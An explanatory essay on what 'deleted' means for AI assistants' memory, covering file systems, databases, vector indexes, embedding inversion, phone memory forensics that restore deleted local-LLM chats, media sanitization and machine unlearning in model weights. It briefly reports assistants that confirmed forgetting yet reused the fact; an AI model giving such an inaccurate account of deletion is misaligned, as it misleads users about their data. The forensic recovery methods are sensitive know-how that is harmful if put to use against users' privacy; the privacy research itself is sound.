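# Is Deleted Information in AI Memory Erased? Removal from an Index, Retention in Storage and Weights, and the Verification of Forgetting

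## What are the different things "deleted" can mean?

Deleting information from a computer system can mean anything from hiding it to destroying it. The difference has come to matter for AI assistants, which now often keep notes about their users between conversations. These assistants run on large language models, which are programs that have learned from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Suppose a user tells an assistant that keeps such notes to forget her home address, and it confirms that it has. A week later she asks it where she lives, and it replies that it does not know.

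Her test supports only the claim that the assistant no longer returns the address, and only for the question she asked. She may also have wanted to ensure that nobody with a given kind of access to the system could recover the address with a given amount of effort. Or she may have wanted the system to be in the state it would have been in if she had never mentioned the address. People use "deleted" to mean any of these three things.

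An item can stop turning up in searches and still be in storage. In a library, the books stand on shelves, and a card catalogue records where each one is. If a librarian burns one book's card, readers who rely on the catalogue will not find that book, although it is still on its shelf. The shelves correspond to the store, which holds the information itself, and the catalogue corresponds to the index, which records where each item is in the store. Anyone willing to search the shelves can still find the book without the catalogue.

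Computers delete files in much this way. In *SoK*, a survey of secure data deletion, Reardon, Basin and Capkun (2013) explain that modern file systems "unlink" a file by marking it as gone in their records, but leave its full contents on the disk. The designers assumed that people delete files to get space back. Users tend to assume, wrongly, that nobody can recover the data afterwards.

Assistants complicate deletion because they store the same information in more than one place. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives examples from three commercial products. After a user asked ChatGPT to forget a fact, it brought the fact up again in the next exchange. After a user removed a fact from the list of saved memories in Microsoft's Copilot, a later reply still referred to it because the chat history also contained it. In Google's Gemini, deleting the user's own messages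 left the assistant's replies, which indirectly revealed the information. If a conversation opens with "I live in Paris", one can delete that message and the reply that repeats it and still work out the city from later answers. These demonstrations don't measure how often deletion fails, but they show that an entry can vanish from the list a user sees while the system goes on using the information. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems with persistent memory, finds the same pattern in research designs, describing forgetting mechanisms that edit one representation of a record but leave summaries and other derived copies in place.

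This condition is usually called suppression. The information remains in the system, but ordinary use no longer brings it out. Sometimes suppression is enough. Ohrimenko's own proposal for thorough deletion tracks every message that drew on the unwanted one and keeps all of them away from the model, without requiring that any be physically destroyed. That would satisfy a user who is tired of hearing about her old flat, but probably not one who worries that someone could steal the disk.

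A memory system can also pass the user's test because it never saved the address. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, built a benchmark that rules this out. Each of its 50 long dialogues has two versions, one with requests to forget and one with small talk in their place, and a system earns credit for forgetting a fact only if it can state that fact in the small-talk version. Further questions try to extract the fact through role play, yes-or-no guesses and step-by-step reasoning, and others check that unrelated memories survive. Across six memory systems and three language models, no combination passed more than 1.5% of the 135 requests end to end. A system can fail by erasing far too much as well as by leaking the fact, so this doesn't mean that 98.5% of requests led to leaks. The result does suggest that most current designs can't forget precisely on request.

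### Beyond recovery, and by whom

Whether someone can recover an item depends on who they are. Reardon and colleagues accordingly define data as securely deleted if an adversary with a stated kind of access to the system cannot recover it. Suppose a company keeps a user's address only in encrypted form. A thief who steals the disk and has ordinary computing power cannot read the address, but a court can if it forces the company to hand over the key. If the company destroys every copy of the key, the court cannot read the address either, even though the data on the disk is unchanged. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), the current guidance from the United States standards institute, NIST, likewise defines cleaning a storage device as making access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort".

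Erasure means that a stated kind of reader can no longer recover the information from the system. Claiming erasure without specifying the kind of reader is incomplete, because the claim can often be true for some readers and false for others.

Even complete erasure of an item may not return a system to the state it would have been in without that item. *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2022) describes a public phone directory that also publishes, every week, how many different people have looked up a number so far. Suppose Alice looks up a number and later asks to be removed. The operator destroys her listing and every record of her visit, so nobody can recover her phone number, but the published total is still one higher than it would have been without her. Similarly, a librarian can burn the book itself and leave a gap on the shelf.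 Computer scientists call a data structure "history independent" when its layout in memory reveals only its present contents, so a deletion leaves no such gap.

Researchers disagree about how strictly to interpret "as if it had never been there." In *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, Garg and colleagues (2020) require that, after deletion, everything outsiders have seen, together with the operator's internal state, look as though Alice had never dealt with the operator. Cohen and colleagues object that no public bulletin board could comply, because other people read Alice's posts while they were up. They instead require only that the operator's final state could plausibly have arisen without Alice, given the messages everyone else sent. If Bob copied Alice's post and reposted it under his own name, the copy may stay.

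So a system can meet this standard while Alice's words remain visible. The three meanings of "deleted" can't be ranked so that each includes the ones below it, partly because data and information are different targets. Reardon and colleagues restrict their survey to data, meaning a particular file or record, and exclude finding every copy and everything derived from it. A person who asks an assistant to forget her address usually has the information in mind.

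### Where an AI system holds information

An AI system stores information in several places, which differ in how long they keep it and how easily anyone can read it. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory in people and machines, lists three: the model's weights, the text the model is currently working on, and external memory. Logs and backups are a fourth, which AI memory researchers mention less often.

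Weights are the numbers that a neural network learns in training and then uses for every answer. A language model turns its input into numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic, which the weights determine. During training, a program shows the network a piece of text, compares the network's prediction of the next word with the actual one, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this across an enormous collection of text. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A conversation does not by itself change the weights, as Ohrimenko points out, so an address that a user types today gets into them only if the developer later trains on that conversation.

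As a model processes a text, it computes intermediate numbers called activations, which carry information about that text. It usually keeps some of them in a cache so that it does not have to process the whole conversation again for each new word. This is why a model can answer questions about something it has just read with no change to its weights, as *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) notes. Such caches usually last for a session. *Learning to Remember* (2026), another survey, contrasts them with changes to the weights, which can persist and alter later behaviour.

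External memory, such as a commercial assistant's saved memories, is text or other data that the system stores outside the model and adds to the input when it seems relevant. Many systems judge relevance by converting each stored item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A vector index then finds the items whose embeddings are closest to the question's.

One message can reach most of these places within days. In an example from *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a paper on erasing assistants' memories by destroying encryption keys, Alice tells an assistant her door code. That evening the assistant writes a summary of the day and a separate fact, both containing the code, and a week later it writes a profile entry from the summary. When Alice asks it to forget her message, all three records still contain the code. Unused database pages, the vector index and last night's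 backup may also contain it. In the paper's test of such copying, a small model that wrote the memories copied 14 of 35 planted secrets word for word into derived notes.

Notes and backups contain a separate item to look for, but weights have no index and no entry for Alice. Developers who want to remove something from a trained model therefore use unlearning, which changes the model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data. They divide the training data into a forget set, whose influence they want to remove, and a retain set, whose influence they want to keep. The natural standard for comparison is a reference model retrained in the same way but without the forget set. This gives "as if it had never held it" a concrete form, although formal definitions of removal are more exact. Because the standard concerns the influence of data, the reference model may still produce Alice's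 address if another page in the retain set contains it.

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, use such a comparison to show that the result can depend on how the model is questioned. They applied an unlearning method in English to Meta's Llama 3, which had first learned invented facts about fictional authors in fine-tuning. A statistical test then compared the model's answers with those of a reference model that had seen only the retain set, and a value above 0.1 counted as successful forgetting. The value was 0.257 for questions in English but 0.0396, a failure, for the same questions in Hindi script. Before the unlearning, the Hindi value had been below one in a quadrillion, so the English procedure had clearly changed the Hindi answers too. The failed test means only that those answers still differed detectably from the reference model's,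 not that the model recited the facts in Hindi. Still, an evaluator who had tested only in English would have reported success. Lizzo and Heck call a language, a paraphrase or an attack an "access path", and they treat inaccessibility as a claim about a stated family of such paths. This is the same relative notion of erasure as before, applied to ways of questioning a model instead of ways of reading a disk.

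### Availability and accessibility

Psychologists had encountered the same problem in people. Someone who hears a list of 48 words can repeat some of them but not others. The missing words may be gone from memory, or they may still be stored but not retrievable. In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) called information available if it is stored in memory and accessible if the person can retrieve it under the current conditions, and they designed an experiment to separate the two.

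They analysed results from 929 high-school students in and around Toronto. Each student heard one list of 12, 24 or 48 words, grouped by category with one, two or four words in each group. A recorded voice named each category before its words, such as "crimes" before "treason" and "theft". The students knew that they had to remember the words and not the category names. Within each class, the only difference in treatment was the answer booklet, which listed the category names for half the students and had numbered blank lines for the other half.

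Students given the category names recalled more words on all nine kinds of list, though the gap was not statistically significant for 12 words in groups of four. The gap was widest for lists of 48 words, each from a different category, where students with the names recalled 19.8 more words (126%), or about 35 compared with 15 or 16. For 24 words in groups of four, the gap was only 1.7 words (15.1 compared with 13.4).

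A student who reads "weapons" could write "bomb" without remembering it, so Tulving and Pearlstone checked how much guessing could have contributed on the list with the modest gain. Students given the category names wrote down 3.1 more answers on average. Based on published word-association norms, chance would produce only about 0.16 correct answers among those, and the real gain was more than ten times that. On the lists with more than one word per category, students who recalled anything from a category recalled an average of 2.32 of its words, with or without the printed name. The names worked roughly like catalogue cards, helping students reach categories they would otherwise have missed altogether without changing how many words they recalled from each category they reached.

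Both halves of a class had heard the same list under the same conditions, so their memories must have held the same amount when the test began. Tulving and Pearlstone concluded that many of the words the unaided students missed were still in memory, and that one cannot infer what a memory contains from what a person can recall. They did not claim that nothing had been lost. Even when given the category names, students missed about a quarter of the words on the 48-word list with one word per category, and the experiment cannot establish whether those words were lost or needed a better cue. Recalling a word after a cue proves that it was stored, but failing to recall it proves very little. Koriat (2000), who adopted the two terms, adds that access varies even when the cues stay the same. In a 1967 experiment he cites, people tried to recall a list three times in a row and remembered only about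 half of the words on all three attempts.

The logic of the test also applies to machines, but an investigator can do more with a machine than with a person. Tulving and Pearlstone could examine a student's memory only by asking, and asking may change it. They gave everyone a second test with the category names but set most of those results aside, because the first test might have altered what was available. An investigator with access to a machine can copy the store and run one test on each copy, so that every test starts from the same state. She can also read a disk byte by byte without querying the system. She can copy a file of weights just as easily, but it is harder to interpret because nothing in the file marks which numbers help to produce which fact.

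## What is left after a file, a database entry or an assistant's saved memory is deleted?

When a file system deletes a file, it removes the name from the file's folder and marks the disk blocks that held the contents as free. The contents stay until the system writes something else there, which may take minutes on a nearly full disk and may never happen on a nearly empty one. Until then, someone can often recover the file by reading the disk block by block. Earlier drafts and temporary copies are usually in other blocks, so overwriting the last version doesn't necessarily remove the text.

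Phones, laptops and many servers now use flash drives, which cannot overwrite a small piece of data in place. A flash chip writes in pages of a few kilobytes but can only erase a large block of pages at once, and each block wears out after a limited number of erasures. When a file changes, the drive's controller therefore writes the new page to an unused location, updates an internal table that translates the computer's addresses into physical ones, and leaves the old page until it erases the whole block. Engineers use the term "wear levelling" for this spreading of writes across the chip. As a result, a program that "overwrites" a file with zeros may write the zeros to a new place and leave the original data intact.

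Flash drives also have more space than the computer can address. In the July 2025 draft of its guidelines for cleaning storage devices, NIST gives the example of a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of physical capacity, of which the user can address 900. User data can end up anywhere in the 1,024, so a program that overwrites every available address may still miss some of it.

A flash drive cannot detect that a file has been deleted, because it does not distinguish the file system's records from other data. With a command called TRIM, the operating system sends the drive a list of addresses that no longer hold live files. The controller can then erase those pages later, and many drives return zeros if anyone reads the addresses before then. Ordinary recovery software therefore tends to find less on a flash drive than on a magnetic disk. But the drive may return zeros only because the controller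 has dropped an entry from its table. The cells keep their charge until the controller erases the block, and a laboratory that reads the chips directly may still find the data.

Other programs may also have made copies. *iPhone forensics expose Signal messages after app removal in U.S. case* (Paganini, 2026) describes a Texas case in which the FBI recovered messages from an iPhone after its owner had removed the messaging app Signal. Removing the app did not delete the traces of those messages that the phone's operating system had kept.

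### Databases

A database packs many records into one file, so deleting a record usually frees no disk blocks. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, deletes a row by noting in the row's header which transaction deleted it. The old version stays because a transaction that started earlier may still need to read it. When a user corrects her address, PostgreSQL likewise writes a new row and keeps the old one for a while. A later clean-up finds the versions that no running transaction can see and makes their space available for reuse, but some of the old bytes may remain until another row overwrites them. SQLite, which many phone apps use, also leaves deleted content in its file unless the developer has switched on a setting that overwrites it with zeros.

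Databases that keep copies of data on several machines often use tombstones, marks that make the database skip an item it still stores. Apache Cassandra, for example, never edits its data files in place, so it handles a deletion by writing a tombstone to a new file. A later process called compaction merges the files and leaves out the deleted item. Cassandra deliberately delays this. Suppose three machines hold copies of an address and one is offline when the user deletes it. If the other two discarded both the address and the tombstone at once, the third machine's copy would look like new data when it came back online, and the system would copy it to the others. By default, Cassandra keeps tombstones for ten days so that every machine has time to receive the deletion.

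Most databases also write each change to a log before applying it, so they can recover from a crash. An address that is no longer in the main file may therefore remain in an old log as well as in a backup.

The conventional database layer of an AI tool often holds the most complete record of a user's dealings with it, according to a guide for lawyers from IARDC, the Illinois body that regulates them.

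### Vector indexes

When an assistant searches its memories by meaning, comparing a question's embedding with every stored embedding takes too long if there are millions of them. Many vector databases therefore link each stored embedding to some of its near neighbours and search by following the links. The best-known design is HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), which Malkov and Yashunin introduced in 2016.

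HNSW arranges vectors in layers. Every vector appears in the bottom layer, layer 0, and in each layer up to a randomly chosen top layer. To choose that top layer, the program picks a random number *u* between 0 and 1, computes −ln(*u*)/ln(*M*), where *M* is the number of links a new vector receives, and rounds down. The share of vectors that reach layer *l* or higher is therefore *M* to the power −*l*. With *M* = 16, one in 16 reaches layer 1 and one in 256 reaches layer 2.

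A search starts at a fixed entry point in the top layer, which holds a few widely spaced vectors, and repeatedly moves to the neighbour closest to the query. When no neighbour is closer to the query than the current vector, the search drops down a layer and continues in shorter steps. In the bottom layer, it keeps a list of good candidates, explores their neighbours too, and returns the closest vectors it has found.

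Each vector is therefore both a stored item and part of the route to others. Suppose four vectors lie on a line at 1, 4, 7 and 9, each linked only to the ones beside it. A search for 9 that starts at 1 passes through 4 and 7. If the database removes 7 without linking 4 to 9, the search stops at 4 and never finds 9, even though 9 is still stored. Real graphs have many more links, so a single removal seldom does this much damage, but many removals can make whole groups of vectors hard to reach.

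To repair the graph, the database has to find every vector that linked to the removed one and choose new neighbours for each. A vector's record in HNSW lists its outgoing links but not its incoming ones, so even finding the affected vectors can require a wide search. Malkov and Yashunin gave procedures for inserting and searching but none for deleting.

Vector databases tend to mark an object as deleted first and repair the search graph later. According to Weaviate's documentation, a deleted object at first remains a full member of the graph. Searches still pass through it but leave it out of their results. A background process, which runs every 300 seconds by default, later reassigns the links and removes the object.

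According to its documentation, Qdrant divides a collection into segments and marks deleted records so that searches ignore them. By default, it rebuilds a segment of at least 1,000 vectors once 20% of them have been marked as deleted. In a segment of 100,000 vectors, a deleted memory could therefore remain until about 20,000 others had also been deleted, unless another maintenance job rewrote the segment first. To rebuild a segment, Qdrant writes a new one and deletes the old files. The vector then remains on disk, in blocks the file system has marked as free, until new data overwrites it or the drive erases it.

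A leftover vector can reveal the deleted text. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris et al., 2023) describes a program trained to turn embeddings back into words. It guesses a text, computes the guess's embedding, compares that with the target and corrects the guess, over several rounds. It recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly (tokens are the words and word fragments in which language models process text). It also recovered full names from the embeddings of clinical notes. It did worse on longer passages, and it had trained on text similar to the passages in the main test, so the 92% doesn't apply to every collection.

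The method needs access to the embedding model because it has to embed its own guesses. Access is often easy to get, since many embedding models are public or for sale. Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, weakened this requirement by translating embeddings from an unknown model into those of a known one. They could then infer some of what the original documents were about, though generally not the exact wording. Saved memories are typically a sentence long, well within the range where Morris and colleagues had most success. If an operator deletes the sentence "The user lives at 14 Elm Street" but keeps its embedding, the address may still be recoverable.

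### One address in an assistant

The user who wants an assistant to forget her home address originally gave it in a chat, and the assistant turned it into a saved memory. If she deletes only the chat, the memory may survive. *What Happens to Deleted AI Chats* (mguhlin, 2025), a blog post about several products, lists deleting saved memories as a separate step for ChatGPT users. If she deletes only the memory, the chat can still reveal the address, as in the Copilot example.

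Even if she deletes both, summaries and other derived notes may still contain the address, just as they still contained Alice's door code. The vector database deletes embeddings on its own schedule. Server logs may hold the request in which she sent the address. Operators usually let backups expire rather than edit them, so restoring one can bring the address back unless the operator repeats every deletion made since the backup.

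Her own computer may hold copies too. According to the Digital Forensics Podcast, conversations with cloud assistants can leave traces in a browser's cache and local databases, and ChatGPT's Mac app previously kept chat histories on the machine. If the developer trained a model on her chat before she deleted it, the model's weights may also carry some of its influence, and none of these deletions changes the weights.

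As of late 2025, OpenAI's help pages stated that a deleted chat disappears from the user's account immediately and from the company's systems within 30 days. OpenAI could keep a chat longer if it had removed identifying details and separated the chat from the account, or if it had to keep the chat for security or legal reasons. It also reserved the right to keep a log of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

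Anthropic's terms at that time likewise gave 30 days for deleted conversations with its assistant, Claude, but the company could keep conversations flagged by its safety systems for up to two years. It had also introduced a five-year retention period for users who allowed training on their chats. Deleting a chat kept it out of future training but did not remove it from models that Anthropic had already trained.

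How long Google keeps a Gemini chat depends on the user's settings and on whether a person has reviewed the chat, as mguhlin also notes. In 2025, Google's terms allowed it to keep reviewed chats for up to three years, separately from the user's account, even if the user deleted their activity. With activity saving switched off, Google still kept chats for up to 72 hours.

Users have few ways to check any of this. Belshaw, in *Privacy by design means what it says on the tin*, quotes a paying ChatGPT customer who lost years of academic work after he turned off data sharing. By his account, OpenAI told him that it could not recover deleted chats and had no backup. This is evidence of what the company would or could restore for a customer, but it doesn't establish that no copy remained in a log.

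A court can also suspend a company's usual deletions. In May 2025, in The New York Times's copyright case against Microsoft and OpenAI, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, because they might contain evidence. *The Illusion of Privacy*, a guide by the law firm WSHB, quotes the instruction to "preserve and segregate all output log data". The order covered ChatGPT's free and ordinary paid plans, and business customers who used OpenAI's programming interface on standard terms. Girvin (2025) notes in *The privacy illusion* that the order excluded enterprise plans and customers with special agreements.

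OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, and the company announced a return to its normal 30-day deletion practice. It continued to store a limited amount of data from April to September 2025, which it said only a small legal and security team could access. A user who deleted a chat in June 2025 would have seen it disappear from her screen just as it would have in March, although the stored data, which she could not see, was handled differently.

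### Deleted conversations in a phone's memory

Some apps run a small language model on the phone instead of on a provider's servers. *Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics* (Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues, Georgia Tech, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy 2026) examines what these apps leave in the phone's working memory after a user deletes a conversation.

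They began with an app called IRIS, which keeps no chat log in storage. Over a five-turn conversation, its activation cache grew from 7.71 to 19.48 megabytes. When they deleted the conversation, the app dropped its pointer to the cache but left the values in place. File systems separate pointers from contents in the same way.

Their tool, ORISA, works from a copy of the app's memory and files. It looks for the conversation's tokens, from which it can restore the text, and for the cached activations. It then loads both into a new session of the same model, so an investigator can ask the model about a conversation the user has deleted.

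The main test covered 60 configurations, combining ten Android apps, three models and two small context windows of 256 and 512 tokens (a context window is the amount of text a model can work with at once). In each session, the researchers gave the model invented project notes, such as a codename and a PIN, until the conversation exceeded 1,024 tokens and the older notes had dropped out of the window. They then deleted the conversation in the app and copied the memory.

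ORISA recovered all the tokens and cached values inside the window. It also recovered an average of 38% of the older tokens and 33% of the older cached values, which the apps could no longer use. (The paper's abstract gives 38.59% as an overall average, but in the detailed results that figure is for one app.) The older material survived because the apps had set aside more memory than the window required and had not yet reused all of it.

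In one session, the researchers gave an app called ChatterUI 100 notes, of which 14 were still inside the context window at the end. After they restored the deleted session and enlarged its window to 1,024 tokens, it correctly listed 26. An investigator could therefore recover more of the deleted conversation than its owner could have got by asking the app just before deleting it. Across all configurations, the restored sessions returned an average of 46 notes, compared with 27 inside the original windows. Most of the notes in the ChatterUI session did not come back because the app had already reused their space before the session was deleted.

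Xu and colleagues also compared restored sessions with originals that were still running. They asked each of 30 pairs of sessions 15 questions, ten about notes from the conversation and five about things nobody had mentioned, and told the models to answer only from the conversation. Both sets answered 291 of the 300 answerable questions correctly and invented answers to 26 of the 150 unanswerable ones. In one case the model supplied a client passphrase it had never received.

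The researchers conclude that investigators can treat a restored session's answers as credible evidence, because the original would have given the same ones. The match is good evidence that the restoration is faithful. But the model makes up an answer to about one in six unanswerable questions, so its answers are poor evidence in the original session or a restored one. The recovered tokens are much safer evidence, since they are the text of the conversation itself.

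It is less clear how long this material lasts, because Xu and colleagues did not measure how recovery declines with time, and every test copied the memory while the app was still running. The traces last until new conversations overwrite them, so continued use should make recovery harder. Their experiments used a phone with its normal access restrictions removed. Police would need specialist tools to copy the memory of an ordinary phone, and Bappah (2025), in *Exploring Runtime Evolution in Android*, argues that such tools have to adapt to changes between versions of Android.

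Closing the app may not erase its data from memory. According to *mzCache* (2026), when a phone runs short of memory, Android moves a model's cache to a compressed area of memory, and if it terminates the app, the whole cache is lost and the model has to compute it again. Although the app can no longer recover the cache, some of the data may remain in the phone's memory. *LEMON* (2026), which presents a tool for copying the memory of Android phones, reports recovering contact details from a password manager that had already terminated, although the phone's storage did not contain them. This shows that terminating an app does not always clear its memory, but the experiment did not involve language models, so it does not show how much of a terminated assistant's cache would survive.

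### What erases stored data

Deletion can leave information behind at every layer, but established methods do erase it. In September 2025, Chandramouli and Hibbard replaced the 2014 version of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* with a second revision, which distinguishes three methods by who they prevent from reading the data and what they do to the device. NIST's July draft explains the distinction in detail.

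"Clear" protects against someone who uses simple techniques through the device's normal interface. "Purge" makes recovery infeasible even for a state-of-the-art laboratory, while leaving the device potentially usable. "Destroy" offers the same protection as "Purge" but makes the device unusable for storing data. Clearing can leave data suppressed rather than erased. For example, some basic phones and office machines offer only a factory reset, which may just delete the pointers to files. The draft counts that as clearing if the interface gives the user no way to retrieve the data.

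Overwriting, the usual way to clear a device, works if the new data lands on top of the old. On a magnetic disk it generally does, and the draft notes that overwriting typically hinders even laboratory recovery. Some organisations used to overwrite disks with different patterns in as many as 39 passes, but the draft advises against this because the extra passes add very little protection. On a flash drive, because of the spare capacity and wear levelling described earlier, no number of passes is guaranteed to reach every copy. Many drives have built-in commands that act on all their storage areas, including those the computer cannot address, but the user has to trust that the manufacturer implemented them correctly. The final revision adds guidance on how to establish that trust and leaves most technical detail to outside standards such as IEEE 2883.

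Burning or melting a storage device until nothing recognisable remains destroys the data, but bending it or shooting a hole through it may leave readable parts. The draft also advises against shredding or pulverising devices for all but the least sensitive data, because modern devices are so dense and hard that these methods may not work. Strong magnets, traditionally used to purge magnetic disks, have to match the disk's resistance to magnetism and are not a reliable way to purge flash storage. Cloud customers cannot use any of these methods, because they have no access to the physical drives and share them with others.

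The draft suggests that cryptographic erasure may be the only viable option for cloud storage. This means destroying the key to encrypted data, as the company did in the earlier example of the thief and the court, and it usually takes a fraction of a second, however large the store. BitRaser, which sells erasure software, says in its summary of the final text that the guidance requires encryption with a strength of at least 128 bits. A random 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible values, so trying them all at a trillion per second would take about 10¹⁹ years.

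That calculation holds only if guessing is the best attack available. A flaw in the encryption could allow a faster attack, and someone who has copied the encrypted data can wait until such a flaw is found. The operator also has to destroy every copy of the key, including any in a backup or held by a third party. Keys may themselves be encrypted with other keys, in which case the operator has to destroy every copy of those too. The method also fails if the data was stored on the device before someone switched encryption on, because unencrypted remnants may survive elsewhere on it.

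A key can also be less well protected than its designers believed. Modern Android phones encrypt nearly everything in their flash memory with keys tied to the device, so that someone who removes the chip cannot read its contents. Recon's *Forgotten TEE keys in plain sight* (2026), a conference talk, reported a decade-old flaw in phones with MediaTek processors that exposed all the user's data on a phone that was switched off. The flaw is a reason to doubt that encrypted data is safe merely because its key is supposed to be out of reach. It is not an argument against destroying keys, because the keys in those phones still existed.

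All these methods work best on whole devices, whereas the user with the address wants to erase one item and keep the rest. The draft recommends cleaning a whole device where possible, because it is hard to verify that data from one part has not spilled into another. But it allows for encrypting parts of a device under different keys and destroying only some of the keys. The design in *Forget the Lineage* applies this idea to an assistant's memories. To erase the address this way, an operator would need to have encrypted the chat, saved memory, summary and embedding under keys that it can destroy without losing everyone else's data.

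The assistant also has to decrypt a memory to use it. Each use can leave a readable copy in working memory or in a log, and destroying the key does not erase those copies. It also does not reverse the changes to a model's weights if a developer trained the model on the decrypted text.

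## Where does a trained model keep a fact, and what would erasing it involve?

A model's weights have no index because training spreads each fact over many of them, whereas a database writes each entry to its own place. Each training step slightly changes a large share of the weights, and the next step, on an unrelated page, changes many of the same ones again. As a result, each weight helps produce many facts.

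Most language models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of component. Attention moves information between the words of a text, and feed-forward layers then process the activations at each word separately. Feed-forward layers contain about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights, and much of the early evidence about where facts sit came from them. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that such a layer has the form of a memory:

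FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V

Here x is the list of activations at the current word. Each row of the matrix K is a "key", and the layer scores how well x matches it. The function f sets negative scores to zero. Each key has a corresponding "value" in the matrix V, and the layer outputs the sum of the values, each multiplied by its key's score.

Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 key-value pairs in each layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys, they collected the 25 pieces of training text that matched it best and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. One key responded to text about television shows, and another to military text ending in "base" or "bases". A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the pairs in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the word that a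 layer's output ranked highest was not the top-ranked word of any single pair in that layer. A prediction therefore draws on hundreds of pairs, each of which typically responds to several patterns. However, the patterns were mostly topics and turns of phrase, and the study did not trace individual facts such as an address.

### A memory with two facts

A much simpler memory, which one can work through by hand, shows why this kind of storage makes deletion difficult. It is called a linear associative memory, and it has a single matrix and no function f. Let the key k₁ = (1, 0) stand for a question about Alice's address and the value v₁ = (3, 1) for the address itself. For Bob, let the key be k₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and the value v₂ = (−1, 2). To store a pair, the memory multiplies each number in the value by each number in the key, which gives a small table written vkᵀ, and adds that table to what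 it already holds:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ = [[3, 0], [1, 0]] + [[−0.6, −0.8], [1.2, 1.6]] = [[2.4, −0.8], [2.2, 1.6]]

Each inner bracket is a row. The 2.4 in the corner is Alice's 3 plus Bob's −0.6, but nothing in W reveals that split.

To look something up, the memory multiplies W by a query q:

Wq = (k₁·q)v₁ + (k₂·q)v₂

k·q, the sum of the products of numbers in the same position, measures how closely the query matches the key. Each key matches itself with strength 1, but the two keys also match each other with strength 0.6. Asking for Alice therefore returns v₁ + 0.6v₂ = (2.4, 2.2), and asking for Bob returns v₂ + 0.6v₁ = (0.8, 2.6). Each answer is closer to the right value than to the wrong one, but includes some of both. Keys at right angles would not interfere. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes a transformer memory built from the same kind of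 sum, which works because the vectors for different words are nearly at right angles.

Suppose an operator has to delete Alice's address. System A keeps W but first passes every query through a filter, P = diag(0, 1), which replaces the query's first number with zero. System B computes WP, stores only that product and destroys W. System C, the standard of comparison, never stored Alice's address and holds only v₂k₂ᵀ.

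| System | Stored matrix | Answer for Alice (k₁) | Answer for Bob (k₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | [[2.4, −0.8], [2.2, 1.6]] | (2.4, 2.2) | (0.8, 2.6) |
| A | same as the original, behind the filter | (0, 0) | (−0.64, 1.28) |
| B | [[0, −0.8], [0, 1.6]] | (0, 0) | (−0.64, 1.28) |
| C | [[−0.6, −0.8], [1.2, 1.6]] | (−0.6, 1.2) | (−1, 2) |

Systems A and B give the same answer to every possible query, because filtering the query and then applying W is the same calculation as applying WP. But W is still intact behind A's filter, so anyone who can bypass the filter and knows the two keys can recover Alice's address. The query (1, −0.75) has no overlap with Bob's key, so W returns exactly (3, 1). Nobody can recover the address from B, because Alice's key has a zero in second place, so her value affected only the first column of W, which the filter wiped out. B would hold the same four numbers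 whatever her address had been. Someone who can only send queries can't get the address from either system, but only B has erased it from the stored numbers. Output tests alone therefore cannot settle whether a model has forgotten, because models that behave identically can store different information.

B's erasure also damaged Bob's entry. His key now returns (−0.64, 1.28), which is v₂ at 64% of its full strength, while C returns v₂ intact. This happened because the filter removed a whole direction from the memory, and part of Bob's key lay in that direction. If the two keys overlap by c, a fraction 1 − c² of Bob's value survives. An overlap of 0.1 would have removed 1% of it, and an overlap of 0.9 would have removed 81%. Crude erasure therefore does the most harm to the facts most closely related to its target. Trained models seem to follow a similar rule. *Entangled Representations Amplify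 Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and the unlearning methods fixed and varied only the model. Under all three methods, models that represented different knowledge more separately lost less of what they were supposed to keep for a given amount of forgetting.

The third difference is in the answer for Alice. A and B return (0, 0), but C, which never learned her address, returns 0.6v₂, a weak version of Bob's. A language model that had never seen Alice's address would also tend to produce a plausible one, based on what it had learned about other people, rather than a blank answer. B holds nothing about the address itself, but its blank answer at exactly that key, like the gap on the library shelf, suggests that somebody removed something.

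An operator who knew Alice's key and value could turn W into C by subtracting v₁k₁ᵀ. The arithmetic of real training looks similar at first. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) shows that one can rewrite any linear layer trained by gradient descent, the usual method of small error-reducing steps, as a key-value memory of its training data:

W = W₀ + Σ eₜxₜᵀ

W₀ is the starting matrix, xₜ is the layer's input at step t, and eₜ is the correction that training made at that step. In principle, a developer who had kept all of these could subtract the terms that came from Alice's page. But the size of each correction depended on the model's state at the time, and after training on Alice's page that state reflected her address. Subtracting her terms would leave the later corrections they had influenced, so the result would generally differ from a model retrained without her page.

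The example omits the nonlinear function f and the many layers of real models, as well as the possibility that a model holds a fact in more than one place.

### From the example to trained networks

The nonlinear step lets a layer separate overlapping keys and so store more. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) gives a formula for building feed-forward layers that store chosen facts. It starts from the observation that language models store facts at the best rate information theory allows. A network that stores facts this efficiently is unlikely to keep a separate set of weights for each one.

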